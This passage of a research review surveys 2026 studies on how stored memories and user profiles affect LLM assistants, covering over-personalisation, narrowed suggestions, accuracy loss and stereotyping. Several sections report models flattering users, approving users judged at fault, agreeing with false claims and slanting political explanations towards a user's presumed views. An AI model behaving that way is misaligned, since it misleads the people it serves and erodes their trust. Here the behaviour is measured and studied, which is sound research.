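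One case involves a coffee drinker who insists on single-origin coffee poured by hand and wants advice on ordering at a market counter. In the second situation of this case, the user has only enough credit for the self-serve urn. When Claude Opus 5 chose from four replies, it picked the house drip coffee. When it wrote its own answer, it began "Skip the urn" and recommended buying food and walking to another shop for coffee later. Lu and colleagues suggest that models may treat a preference as a requirement and look for ways to satisfy it before checking whether it applies. The four replies may help by showing the model that it can set the preference aside.

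The memory list caused most of the overuse. Lu and colleagues scored how far each answer relied on the preference, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (explicitly). In situations where the preference should not have applied, six models averaged between 65 and 84 with the memory list and between 8 and 16 without it.

### Answers that hedge

The percentages for written answers exclude pairs in which either answer offered both a preference-based option and a general one without choosing between them, such as "X if you're alone, Y if you have company". After this and other checks, between 1,011 and 1,153 pairs remained for each model. The exclusion stops a model from succeeding by covering every possibility, but it also means that PairPref's low success rates apply only to answers that choose one option. Since Mara hasn't said what her colleagues eat, it may be exactly the help she needs if an assistant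 suggests a vegetarian lasagne, or a roast with a vegetarian main course if they eat meat.

The scoring is also strict, since even implicit use of the preference in the wrong situation fails the pair. A language model did the scoring, and no humans checked its judgements of the written answers.

Two annotators checked a sample of 200 pairs, but only after the researchers had revised the situations in 107 of them. The annotators agreed on 99.25% of judgements about whether the preference applied, and both confirmed the intended answers for 180 pairs, including all 93 that had not been revised. People can therefore usually tell whether a preference applies, although the check does not directly measure the quality of the full set given to the models.

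### Shorter lists and stricter instructions

Shortening the list of 16 memories did little to reduce the failures. Lu and colleagues cut it to five, keeping the target preference and four memories on similar subjects, and repeated the multiple-choice test with five models. Success fell by about two points at worst (DeepSeek V4 Pro) and rose by 4.6 at best (GPT-6 Astra). Four of the five models chose the preference slightly more often in the situation where it didn't apply. Replacing the other 15 memories with unrelated ones also made little difference.

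A stricter prompt, which explained that a preference can be true without applying to the current situation, had more effect. In the multiple-choice test, it reduced Claude Opus 5's wrong use of preferences from 11.5% to 3.6%, but also reduced its correct use from 76.4% to 67.6%. Both rates fell for seven of the eight models, all except Gemini 3.5 Flash. Results were mixed for written answers.

| Model | Wrote properly in both, usual prompt | Wrote properly in both, stricter prompt |
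|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 17.9% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 18.3% | 20.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 5.7% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13.5% | 11.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 10.6% | 9.5% |

Even GPT-6 Astra, which improved most, still used the preference in both answers for 54.0% of pairs.

Deciding separately, before writing, whether a preference applies may be more promising. Lu and colleagues asked a classifier to judge whether each preference was relevant to the request and, separately, whether it applied in the situation. For 98.6% of pairs, the classifier judged the preference relevant both where it applied and where it didn't, so a check on relevance alone would remove almost nothing. It did much better on the second question, judging that the preference applied in 87.9% of the situations where it did and 25.2% of those where it didn't. This 62.7-point gap is close to the 64.9 points that Claude Opus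 5 achieved when choosing among replies. Lu and colleagues did not test whether models write better answers when given these decisions, and the models might still use a rejected preference.

### Why stored preferences spread into answers

In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of over-personalisation in systems that search a user's memories automatically. Their 1,700 questions test for needless personal references, repeated use of the same preferences and excessive agreement with the user. The memories come from long conversations involving 20 people. Across six models and four memory systems, adding memory lowered the overall score by between 26.2% and 61.1%.

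The comparison measures only harm. A model without memories can't make an irrelevant remark about the user's hobbies, so it scores almost perfectly on that part of the test, but it also can't help with a personal request. Comparing memory systems with each other is more useful. On questions unrelated to the user's interests, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 without memory, 77.6 with simple retrieval, and 38.0 with MemU, a more elaborate system that summarises memories.

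Hu and colleagues found that the systems retrieve memories even when none are relevant. For example, if a user who often talks about cooking asks how the web protocols HTTP and HTTPS differ, the search may still return memories about food. A minimum similarity score would block some of these. It would help less with what the paper calls baiting questions, which sound related to the user's interests but don't call for personal information. The memories MemU retrieved for these questions were, on average, about 80% similar to them.

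The models then gave the memories too much weight. Adjusted for length, their attention to memory text was on average more than twice their attention to the question. High attention doesn't prove that the memories shaped the answer, but a case that Feng and colleagues examined in RPEval shows a more direct effect. A user who enjoyed lively gatherings at home asked for a gift for a moody cat. Words such as "reunion" and "lively" had almost no chance of appearing in the answer without the preference in the prompt, but became much more likely with it.

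Filtering or condensing the memories before the model answers helped only partly. The methods that reduced over-personalisation the most (by up to 20.0%) often made the model worse at using memories it needed, with drops of up to 8.5% on a separate test. Methods that preserved this ability reduced over-personalisation by at most 6.7%.

Changing how the prompt presents the memories can also help a little. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, grouped memories by area of life instead of giving the model one long list. Across seven models, their best format reduced the influence of memories from unrelated areas by an average of 8.8%, without making answers that needed the memories less useful. Grouping could discourage a model from mentioning Mara's night shifts in a recipe. It would help less in deciding what her guests should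 eat, because her diet and the dinner both belong under food.

### Useful suggestions that disappear

An answer can also be over-personalised without mentioning anything about the user. A model told that Mara is a nurse who likes quick meals might leave out a slow-cooked stew that would suit a dinner party, and she would have no way of noticing. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this narrowing in 13 models with a set of tests called PRISK.

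One study combined 100 open-ended requests for advice with 50 user profiles and pooled all the suggestions the models made, about 20 for each request. It then identified which suggestions would be useful to each user and measured recall, the share of those suggestions that an answer included. Recall fell for all 13 models when the prompt included a profile.

| Model | No personal information | Profile | Retrieved memories | Both |
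|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.4% | 34.2% | 66.4% | 35.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 86.5% | 46.9% | 85.1% | 39.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.2% | 40.1% | 46.4% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 77.8% | 50.4% | 53.0% | 48.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 37.0% | 54.4% | 22.1% |

The profile generally did more damage than the memories. One reason may be that the profile was always in the prompt, while the system searched the memories only when it judged that a request needed it. That check may also explain why retrieved memories caused few needless personal references in PRISK but many in OP-Bench.

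Needless references and narrowing were separate problems. GPT-5.4-mini scored 97.3 out of 100 for avoiding needless references to the profile, yet its recall fell by almost half. A two-step prompt, which made the model consider whether the personal information was necessary before answering, mostly fixed the needless references but not the narrowing. Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding them rose from 15.6 to 91.0, but its recall rose only from 30.6% to 38.9%, far below the 83.0% it reached with no personal information. A service that checks only for needless references could therefore miss most of the narrowing.

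Low recall is sometimes acceptable. If Mara's profile says she likes short answers, four good dishes may serve her better than ten. Wang and colleagues found that annotators' ratings of usefulness did not track the measured changes, and they leave the question of how much narrowing is acceptable to later studies of real users. Recall is also measured against a language model's list of useful suggestions, though human annotators agreed with about 84% of the entries they checked.

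### Knowing a preference and failing to use it

Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, studied under-personalisation. They took 1,000 preferences of 50 simulated users and tested each one twice. One question asks about the preference directly, such as "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" The other presents a task where it should matter, such as planning a spring picnic, without mentioning it. The two results show whether a bad suggestion comes from forgetting the allergy or from failing to act on it:

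utilisation rate = preferences recalled and acted on / all preferences recalled

None of the 16 systems acted on more than about two-thirds of the preferences it could recall. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, with the full history in its prompt. GPT-4o-mini, a much older and smaller model, acted on 16.3% with the full history and 54.6% with Mem0, a memory system that stores separate facts from conversations.

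To test whether a model acted on a preference, a judge compared each answer with one the same model had written without memory. The answer passed only if it took better account of the preference, so a good personalised answer might fail if the one written without memory already suited the user.

To find where the process broke down, the researchers examined 722 cases in which the system with Mem0 had recalled a preference but not acted on it. They first gave the model the original conversation containing the preference. This fixed 30.7% of the cases, which suggests the search had failed to find the right record. They then replaced the conversation with a plain statement, such as "This user has a pollen allergy". That fixed another 53.0%, where the model had the conversation but hadn't worked out what it implied. In the remaining 16.2%, the model still ignored the preference.

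The causes of failure depended on how the user revealed the preference. When the user stated it outright, the search caused almost half of the failures, perhaps because a request for picnic ideas shares few words with a remark about hay fever. When the user mentioned it only in passing, such as in an email the assistant was polishing, 69.6% of the failures came from not understanding the conversation.

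This helps reconcile the study with RPEval, where under-personalisation was rare. RPEval usually gives the model a short, explicit preference next to the request, and models then tend to use it whether or not it applies. In a long history, the same preference is easy to miss. Turning the history into plain statements makes models more likely to use the preferences in it, but it also produces the kind of prompt in which they tend to apply preferences that aren't relevant.

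The systems were worst at using preferences related to health and therapy, where mistakes can matter most. In the paper's opening example, an assistant has stored a user's peanut allergy from an email but later recommends pad thai with crushed peanuts on top. The two possible errors have very different costs here. If p is the probability that a preference applies, using it has the lower expected cost when

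p > cost of using it wrongly / (cost of using it wrongly + cost of ignoring it wrongly)

If serving peanuts to someone with an allergy is 99 times as bad as needlessly avoiding them, the assistant should avoid them whenever there is more than a 1% chance that the allergy matters. For a taste in tableware, where both errors might be about equally bad, the threshold is 50%. An assistant told to use memories sparingly would apply the same caution to both preferences, so it might remove the vase from the camping list but could also put peanuts back in the pad thai.

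## Effects on accuracy and on agreement with the user

Personal information in the prompt can affect answers that it shouldn't. A user's nut allergy, for example, should change a recipe, but not the answer to a chemistry question or a judgement about who is right in a quarrel. This can happen in three ways that are easy to confuse.

Suppose Mara once told her assistant that rice left out overnight is safe if she reheats it. If she later asks whether she can serve last night's rice to her colleagues and the assistant says yes, its answer is factually wrong. If she cancels the dinner an hour before it starts, asks whether that was wrong and gets only reassurance, the assistant has approved too readily. If she asks about a proposed meat tax and gets only the arguments in favour because her profile says she is vegetarian, the explanation is slanted towards her presumed views.

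Excessive approval and slanted explanations are both forms of sycophancy. Sycophancy can also cause factual errors, as in the rice example, but such errors have other causes too. A model might get a calculation wrong because it kept the answer short.

### Approval in personal advice

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) used the real chat histories of 38 students at US colleges. For two weeks, the students sent a chatbot running GPT-4.1 Mini whatever they would normally ask a language model. Each student sent an average of 90 messages, and the average history was about 34,000 tokens long.

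To measure approval, the researchers took ten stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged the writer to be at fault in all ten. ChatGPT rewrote the stories as problems that any student might have, each ending with a version of "Was I wrong?" Five models then gave advice with no personal information, with a participant's conversations, or with a memory profile distilled from those conversations. An LLM judge counted an answer as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user had done something wrong. On a sample of 300 answers, the judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

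| Model | Sycophantic answers, no personal information | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

The paper writes these changes as percentages, but they are percentage points. With a memory profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from approving in 30% of cases to approving in roughly three-quarters of them. (The figures come from a regression and strictly describe one reference group of participants, but gender and political views made no significant difference.)

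The profile may not account for the whole effect, because the prompt that contained it also instructed the model to personalise its answer. Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information about the user. They didn't test the profile without the instruction, so their study can't separate the effects of the two.

The researchers also tested prompts that contained no information about the user. They joined unrelated conversations, generated by ChatGPT and mostly about facts and writing tasks, until the text was as long as a participant's real history. These prompts raised approval by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 for GPT-4.1 Mini. For Gemini and GPT-4.1 Mini, the real conversations had about the same effect (12 and 4 points), so most of that effect may not depend on information about the user. A long series of cooperative exchanges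 might be enough to make these models less critical. The Llama figures are less reliable because the model produced gibberish with many of the long prompts, and the researchers had to discard 55% of the unrelated contexts and 38% of the real ones.

### Separating the user from the conversation

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) varies the profile and the conversation independently to find out which part of a personalised prompt causes the agreement. Its test set, SycoDrift, has 3,298 messages. Each makes a claim that is false, disputed or impossible to verify, and suits one particular simulated user. An LLM judge with information about each claim's validity flags only answers that fail to challenge a claim when they should, since agreement is sometimes appropriate. The judge matched human labels on about 92% of the examples checked.

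The profile was a single paragraph describing either the user or a very different person. The conversation was about 32,000 tokens long and was either the user's own, another user's, a set of questions on maths, science and coding, or a mixture of these. The table shows the average change across 14 models, compared with sending the message alone.

| Added to the prompt | Change in inappropriate agreement |
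|---|---|
| The user's profile | +6.97 points |
| The user's profile, then the user's conversation | +3.53 points |
| The user's profile, then maths and science | +2.42 points |
| Personal conversation, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 points |
| Another person's profile | Little change |
| Maths and science, no profile | −1.45 points |

A profile makes the model more likely to agree with the user when the profile fits the message. For example, if a user claims that people who work nights need less sleep, a profile describing her as a nurse on night shifts may make the claim seem to come from experience, while one describing her as a retired accountant would not.

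Personal conversations had a separate effect regardless of whose they were, since another user's conversation also raised agreement. Conversations about maths and science lowered agreement slightly, so length alone doesn't explain the increase. This narrows the possible explanations for the result with unrelated conversations in Jain and colleagues' study, but doesn't fully explain it, because those conversations weren't personal either.

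The profile mattered less when a conversation came between it and the message. It added 3.87 points after a conversation about maths and science (from −1.45 to +2.42), but only 1.82 after the user's own conversation. The profile was about equally far from the message in both cases, so distance can't explain the difference. The user's conversation had probably already conveyed much of what was in the profile.

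All 14 models became more agreeable with a matching profile, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Without any personal information, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages in which the user seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% of those in which the user seemed open to it. The profile's effect was the same whether the stakes were medium or high.

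Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only weak support in three datasets of human preferences for the common explanation that sycophancy arises because annotators reward flattery during training. In a dataset from Anthropic, annotators preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference for agreement was also often strongest where the user was right.

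### A warmer tone with the same verdict

Another person's profile had little effect, which fits the results of Kelley and Riedl (2026) in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*. They gave nine models 250 stories from the same Reddit forum, with and without a persona built from randomly chosen traits, such as age, education and personality. An LLM judge compared the two answers to each story.

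The personalised answer was more emotionally validating in 63.8% of comparisons and more tentative in 68.3%, but it placed more responsibility on the user in only 50.3%, about what chance would give. The random personas therefore softened the tone without changing the verdict. Jain and colleagues may have found a different result because their memory profiles described the person whose history was used, and because they instructed the model to personalise.

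On general requests for advice, the personalised answer was more accepting of the user's view of the problem in only 26.8% of comparisons. For example, if Mara asks how to stop her colleagues disliking her cooking and her persona describes her as anxious, the model might question whether they dislike it. This could be useful, but the model could also be wrong about Mara, and the study didn't check whether such challenges were right.

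When the user announced strong disagreement, the personalised reply was more open and less confident in 72.6% of comparisons. Kelley and Riedl also ran ten-round debates with one model, Qwen3 235B. Adding a persona didn't make the model abandon its position more often, but rebuttals based on the persona's experiences, values and relationships did.

Kelley and Riedl conclude that personalisation makes a model more independent when it acts as an adviser and less independent when it acts as a peer. But their tests didn't isolate the effect of the role, because the debates and the advice also differed in subject and in what the judge measured, and the personal rebuttals used different arguments from the ordinary ones.

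### Explanations slanted to the user's politics

Jain and colleagues measured political slant separately, with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini. Each model explained one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, such as immigration or taxes, with and without a participant's conversations in the prompt. The participants rated from 1 to 4 how closely each explanation reflected their own politics.

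Conversations made no significant difference on average. What mattered was whether the model could work out the user's views from them. The researchers had each model guess the participant's politics, and the participant scored the guess from −2 (very inaccurate) to +2 (very accurate), with 0 if the model declined to guess. They then estimated

change in rating = b₁ + b₂ × accuracy of the guess

leaving out the terms for gender and political views. The value of b₁ was not significantly different from zero for either model, but b₂ was 0.20 for Claude and 0.12 for GPT-4.1 Mini. A very accurate guess therefore went with a rating 0.40 or 0.24 points higher than no guess at all. Claude understood the politics of 45% of participants reasonably well, and GPT-4.1 Mini those of 71%.

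By contrast, approval in personal advice didn't depend significantly on how well the model understood the user's personality. A service that keeps politics out of its memory, as Claude does unless the user opts in, may therefore reduce slant without making its personal advice more critical. The researchers didn't test slant with memory profiles, which had the largest effect on approval for three of the five models.

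### When memory stores a misconception

*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested cases like Mara's mistake about the rice. In its benchmark, MIST, a simulated user expresses a misconception in conversation. The model later answers a multiple-choice question where that misconception supports one of the wrong options. The questions cover science, medicine and moral dilemmas on which crowd workers had largely agreed.

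The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched to the wrong option on questions it had answered correctly without the conversation. Mem0, MemOS and Zep are commercial memory systems that extract short facts from conversations.

| Information from the earlier conversation | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
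| Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The memories did more harm than the conversations they came from, mainly because they tended to keep the user's belief and lose the assistant's correction. The assistant might have told Mara that reheating doesn't make the rice safe, but the stored memory could still be "Believes reheated rice is safe". On the moral dilemmas, Mem0's error rate was 43.7% when the assistant had supported the misconception and 42.1% when it had objected. For Zep, which keeps more of what the assistant said, the rates were 24.8% and 15.7%. Mem0's rate fell to 6.9% if the user had accepted the correction.

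The prompt's description of the information also affected the error rate. Given the same full conversation, the model made the error in 12.6% of moral dilemmas under a minimal prompt and in 21.4% when the prompt presented the conversation as memory. Such a label can apparently make a model more likely to follow the user, like the instruction to personalise in Jain and colleagues' study.

Memory could also improve accuracy. When the user had been right and the model had at first been wrong, the model switched to the correct answer with Mem0 on 37.8% of the science and medical questions and 86.7% of the moral ones. The memory systems made the model follow the user's beliefs whether those beliefs were right or wrong.

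Bensal and colleagues tried three changes to Mem0 and checked that each still let the model recall facts from long conversations.

| Version | Errors on moral dilemmas | Accuracy on recall questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original Mem0 | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Warning that memories may contain misconceptions | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Assistant's messages included in the extraction | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| Summary of both sides instead of separate facts | 12.8% | 75.7% |

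The second change labels the assistant's messages as the user's before passing them to Mem0, so the resulting memories often attribute both the belief and its correction to the user. Summaries avoid this problem, but this version could not update old ones, so contradictions could build up over a longer history.

### Preferences about the form of an answer

A preference can also cause errors when it involves no belief about the subject. If Mara asks for help with a drug calculation and the model skips the intermediate steps because she likes short answers, it may get the dose wrong.

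Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*, looked for such errors with PERG, a test based on multiple-choice questions about academic subjects, common misconceptions and everyday knowledge. They added a relevant preference, such as a liking for concise explanations, and measured

breakage = correct answers that became wrong / answers that were correct without the preference

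GPT-4.1 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model did best of the 14 models, with breakage rates of about 5%. The rate was 11.5% for GPT-4o-mini and 26% for Mistral-7B. Irrelevant preferences, such as a vegan diet for a question about computing, could be as damaging as relevant ones. The large Llama model's breakage rate was 5.6% with a relevant preference, 5.5% with irrelevant ones and 6.9% with a mixture.

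The type of preference mattered on some questions. On questions about common misconceptions, which usually have short answers, a preference for clarity or brevity did the least harm, and one for context or practical examples did more. A preference for brevity could still interfere with answering questions that required several steps of reasoning.

These rates overstate the loss of accuracy. Breakage counts answers that went from right to wrong but not those that went from wrong to right. Models also give different answers from one run to the next. In MIST, GPT-5.2 abandoned 2.2% of its correct science and medical answers even when the prompt contained no earlier conversation. PERG also identifies the model's choice by its option letter, and answers written with a preference in the prompt were less likely to include one, so some answers marked wrong may have had the right content.

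The proposed remedy, Pref-Aligner, answers the question without access to the user's preference, then edits the answer to fit that preference if necessary, much as *Reflective Personalization Optimization* rewrites a finished draft. With it, the large Llama model's breakage rate fell to between 1.1% and 1.2% for all three kinds of preference. This is some evidence that such rewriting can preserve facts, at least when the question is multiple choice and the preference concerns only the form of the answer.

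### Histories that resemble the question

*When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger errors. Its benchmark, PFQABench, pairs each of 500 long user histories with two questions. One asks about the user and requires the history to answer. The other is a factual question that resembles something in the history, but the history doesn't contain the answer. The researchers chose these factual questions because they expected them to be the most confusing.

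The table shows results when the system retrieved parts of the history for the prompt. FPPS is the researchers' correction method.

| Model | Factual questions, history → with FPPS | Personal questions, history → with FPPS |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.8% → 80.4% | 35.6% → 34.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.4% → 79.2% | 35.6% → 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 30.0% → 80.0% | 38.8% → 36.0% |

Sun and colleagues attribute the errors to entanglement inside the model. Let h(x) be the list of numbers that represents the prompt inside the model when it contains only the question, and h(x, P) the list when it also contains the history. The shift caused by the history is

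v = h(x, P) − h(x)

Adding information about the user to the prompt shifts the model's internal representations. If this shift partly overlaps with the direction the model uses to represent factual information, it will also disturb how the model represents facts.

The evidence for this mechanism is indirect. The researchers averaged the numbers over all the words in each answer and found that the user history shifted these averages more when the personalised answer was wrong. But wrong answers usually contain different words from right ones, so their numbers would differ whatever caused the error.

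FPPS (Factuality-Preserving Personalized Steering) works in three steps:

1. It finds the layer of the model where the history most changes the probability of the correct answer.
2. A small classifier reads the numbers at that layer and estimates the risk r, between 0 and 1, that the history is distorting a fact.
3. If r reaches a threshold, FPPS subtracts v and so removes the history's effect at that layer. Below the threshold, it makes a smaller adjustment.

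The smaller adjustment is

h ← h + γ(r − 0.5)s

where γ sets its strength and s points from typical personal answers towards typical factual ones. A risk above 0.5 moves the model towards factual answers, and a lower risk moves it towards the user's history.

Most of the improvement came from removing the history's effect. With the small adjustment alone, Qwen2.5-7B's factual accuracy rose only from 40.4% to 43.6%. The classifier may also be recognising the type of question rather than detecting distortion. That would be enough to separate its training examples, which were factual questions that the history had spoiled and personal questions that the history had made answerable. A service without access to the model's internals could try the same idea by leaving the history out of the prompt when a question is purely factual.

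Sun and colleagues also simulated the effect on learners. Small Llama models acted as students, and larger models taught them the answers to 100 questions that the students had got wrong. Students with personalised teachers scored 10.5% lower on average than those with ordinary teachers, and FPPS recovered 7.0%.

This comparison was unfair to the personalised teachers. The ordinary teachers were told to explain the answer in detail, step by step, as if to a beginner, while the personalised ones were told to answer concisely from the chat history. The personalised teachers' students may have learned less because their lessons were shorter. The students were also played by language models, which makes the results weak evidence about people.

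### Why the accuracy results differ

Kelley and Riedl found that personalisation had almost no effect on accuracy. They gave nine models about 500 philosophy questions and 500 law questions, each with a statement that the user strongly believed a particular wrong answer. Half the prompts also contained one of the random personas. On the philosophy questions, adding a persona did not significantly change how often eight of the nine models agreed with the wrong belief. On the law questions, Mistral Small agreed with the wrong belief less often when the prompt contained a persona (57.2%) than when it did not (67.8%).

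The user's stated belief lowered accuracy on philosophy by an average of 14 points without a persona and 15 points with one, so the persona added only about one point to the drop. The comparison measured only that added effect, so its result doesn't mean that the models resisted the user.

| Study | Personal information | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelley and Riedl | Random traits and a wrong belief | The wrong belief alone | Little or no extra agreement |
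| Okite and colleagues | Preferences, relevant or not | No preference | About 5% of correct answers lost by the best models |
| Bensal and colleagues | Stored memory of a misconception | Full conversation with the misconception | More errors, especially on moral dilemmas |
| Sun and colleagues | History similar to the question | The same prompt with the history's effect reduced | Very large losses in small models |

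The content of the personal information explains much of the disagreement. A user's age and temperament don't affect the right answer to a philosophy question, but a stored misconception points to a particular wrong answer. In a real assistant, the wrong belief might come from memory. Kelley and Riedl included that belief in both conditions they compared, so they would not have counted its effect as personalisation.

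The instructions also differed. The PFQABench prompts told the model to answer the question "based on the relevant chat history", even when the history couldn't contain the answer. A model that follows this instruction faithfully will get the factual question wrong. Kelley and Riedl gave no instructions about how to use the persona and allowed only a single letter as the answer, so the model had no explanation to adapt to the user. In PERG, the model could write more, so a style preference had more opportunity to interfere.

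The smaller effects may not conflict. PERG reports a loss of roughly four or five points for the best models, and with about 500 questions, a difference of that size in a single model could easily fail to reach significance.

### Expert roles for the model

Giving the model the role of an expert can also improve style but reduce accuracy. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found that expert roles raised scores in five of eight categories of a writing and conversation test, including writing, extracting information and explaining science, but lowered them in maths, coding and the humanities. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, accuracy dropped from 71.6% without a role to 68.0% with a short description of an expert and 66.3% with a long one.

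In one example, Mistral-7B was asked for the probability that two dice add up to at least three. Without a role, it correctly answered 35/36, since only a pair of ones gives less than three. When given the role of a maths expert, it counted nine such outcomes instead of 35. Hu and colleagues suggest that a role directs the model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts, though they didn't test this explanation directly. They also trained models to adopt a role only for requests where it had improved the answer, which kept the gains in style without the loss of accuracy.

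## Identity cues, stereotypes and private details

A model can also adapt its answer to traits that the prompt never states. If the prompt describes Mara as a nurse, the model may suggest a yoga class because it associates yoga with nurses. A name can have a similar effect, since it often suggests a person's gender, age or ethnicity. The subjects and wording of earlier conversations can also suggest traits. In Jain and colleagues' study, models inferred many participants' politics from them. Even if such an association is accurate for a group, it may be wrong about Mara.

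In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented users, typically a job and one or two hobbies. The models then wrote six kinds of text, including gift recommendations and a description of the user's home, and an LLM judge classified every claim about the user. On average, 10.5% of the claims relied on stereotypes and 31.1% had no basis. Stereotypes were most common in the descriptions of homes (19.8%), where a model might give a software engineer a modern, functional apartment. Describing a home forces the model to invent details, but 8.8% of the claims in gift recommendations, which don't require invention, also relied on stereotypes.

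### One identity, six cues

Researchers studying bias usually tell the model about the user in one way, such as by giving a name, and check whether its answers differ between groups. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) tested whether the conclusions depend on which cue is used. They used six cues. Four gave a name or an explicit statement of identity, in either the user's message or the system prompt (the service's own instructions to the model). The other two were earlier conversations, written either by real people or by language models playing users.

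Each cue conveyed one of three genders, four ethnic groups or three age groups. Seven models, including GPT-4o-mini and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, answered 1,666 questions. Some asked for medical, legal, political, salary or benefits advice. Others asked whether a medical claim was true or who was at fault in a quarrel from Reddit, and the rest asked for a text on a political issue.

The table shows how Gemma 3 27B answered one yes-or-no health question. Without any cue, it answered yes.

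| Cue | Woman | Non-binary person | Man |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The user is …" | No | Yes | No |
| "I am …" | No | No | No |
| Name, in either position | No | No | Yes |
| Earlier conversation, real or generated | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A researcher who used names would conclude that the model favours men on this question, while one who used conversations would find no difference. (No name reliably indicates that someone is non-binary, so the researchers used unisex names.)

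Across all the questions, results with different cues correlated at 0.91 to 0.96, probably because an answer depends mostly on the question. The remaining differences still changed the conclusions about bias. Weeber and colleagues made 24 comparisons for each cue, pairing each of eight tasks with gender, ethnicity and age. Names in the system prompt led to significant differences between groups in 1 of the 24, real conversations in 9, and explicit statements in the user's message in 20. Another cue reproduced the differences found with real conversations in only 2 of those 9 comparisons, and it was a different cue each time.

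The type of cue could also reverse the direction of a difference. On the Reddit quarrels, models tended to agree with the forum's verdict more often for Black users than for White users when the cue was a conversation, but less often when the cue was an explicit statement.

Each group received 52,500 answers per cue on the Reddit quarrels, enough to make a gap of about one percentage point statistically significant. Some gaps were larger, with accuracy for non-binary users more than five points below that for men. The results for conversations are less certain, despite the many answers, because only five conversations represented each group and some of the differences may come from what those particular people talked about.

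User personas often state identity explicitly, so a test that uses only names may miss much of their effect. Using only explicit statements, however, may exaggerate the effect on users who never describe themselves. Weeber and colleagues therefore recommend testing several cues.

### What a group reveals about one person

Demographic descriptions say little about an individual's opinions. Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, cite an older study by Hu and Collier, in which traits such as gender, age and education explained less than 10% of the variation in people's answers on most subjective tasks. Even at 10%, the typical error of a prediction shrinks only to

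√(1 − 0.10) = 0.95

of its original size. If people's ratings typically differ from the average by one point, a prediction based on these traits would typically be wrong by 0.95 points.

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) reports a similar limit with data from a US health and nutrition survey. After calibration, models could estimate population averages, but predicting one person's response remained difficult. The model cannot distinguish between people with the same demographic description, although they may differ in tastes, cooking skills and income.

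Better knowledge of the group doesn't solve this. Suppose 80% of the people who fit a description would answer yes to a question. Given only the description, a model is most accurate if it always predicts yes, but it will then be wrong about the other 20%.

Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, study people whose views are unlikely given the rest of their description, such as a climate activist who opposes phasing out coal because of concerns about the stability of the electricity grid. They gave three small models backstories based on real participants in US surveys and asked the models to predict those participants' answers. With prompting alone, the models were right only 27% to 29% of the time. All three scored 13.8% on politics and 24.5% on journalism, so they may have been giving the same answers whatever the backstory.

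Training extra components raised the average to between 38% and 41%. Chu and colleagues attribute the original failures to stereotyping, but their main comparison of typical and atypical people measures word overlap and vocabulary variety rather than how often the models got each group's views right. The prompted models also scored almost the same for both groups.

*The Personalization Mirage* tests larger models. A third of its users fit a stereotype, such as a female nurse who enjoys yoga, and another third defied one, such as a male kindergarten teacher who competes in powerlifting. All 12 models made more unsupported claims about users who fit a stereotype (44.8% overall) than about those who defied one (37.0%). Models may have fewer stock details to add when a user's combination of traits is unusual. But these rates include unsupported claims that happened to be true, so the claims about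 users who defied a stereotype could be fewer but more often wrong.

Models may make stereotyped inferences about users even when users state their identity. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) tested cases in which users stated one identity but their conversations contained stereotyped signals of another, such as a woman with interests that people associate with men. Sun and colleagues cite this study and two others as evidence that such inferences can persist.

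### Using identity where it is relevant

Ignoring identity altogether would also make some answers worse. Weeber and colleagues point out that extreme tiredness and nausea may not be an emergency for most men but are symptoms of a heart attack for many women. Giving everyone the same advice about these symptoms could put women at risk. Age can determine whether someone qualifies for a pension, and location determines which laws apply.

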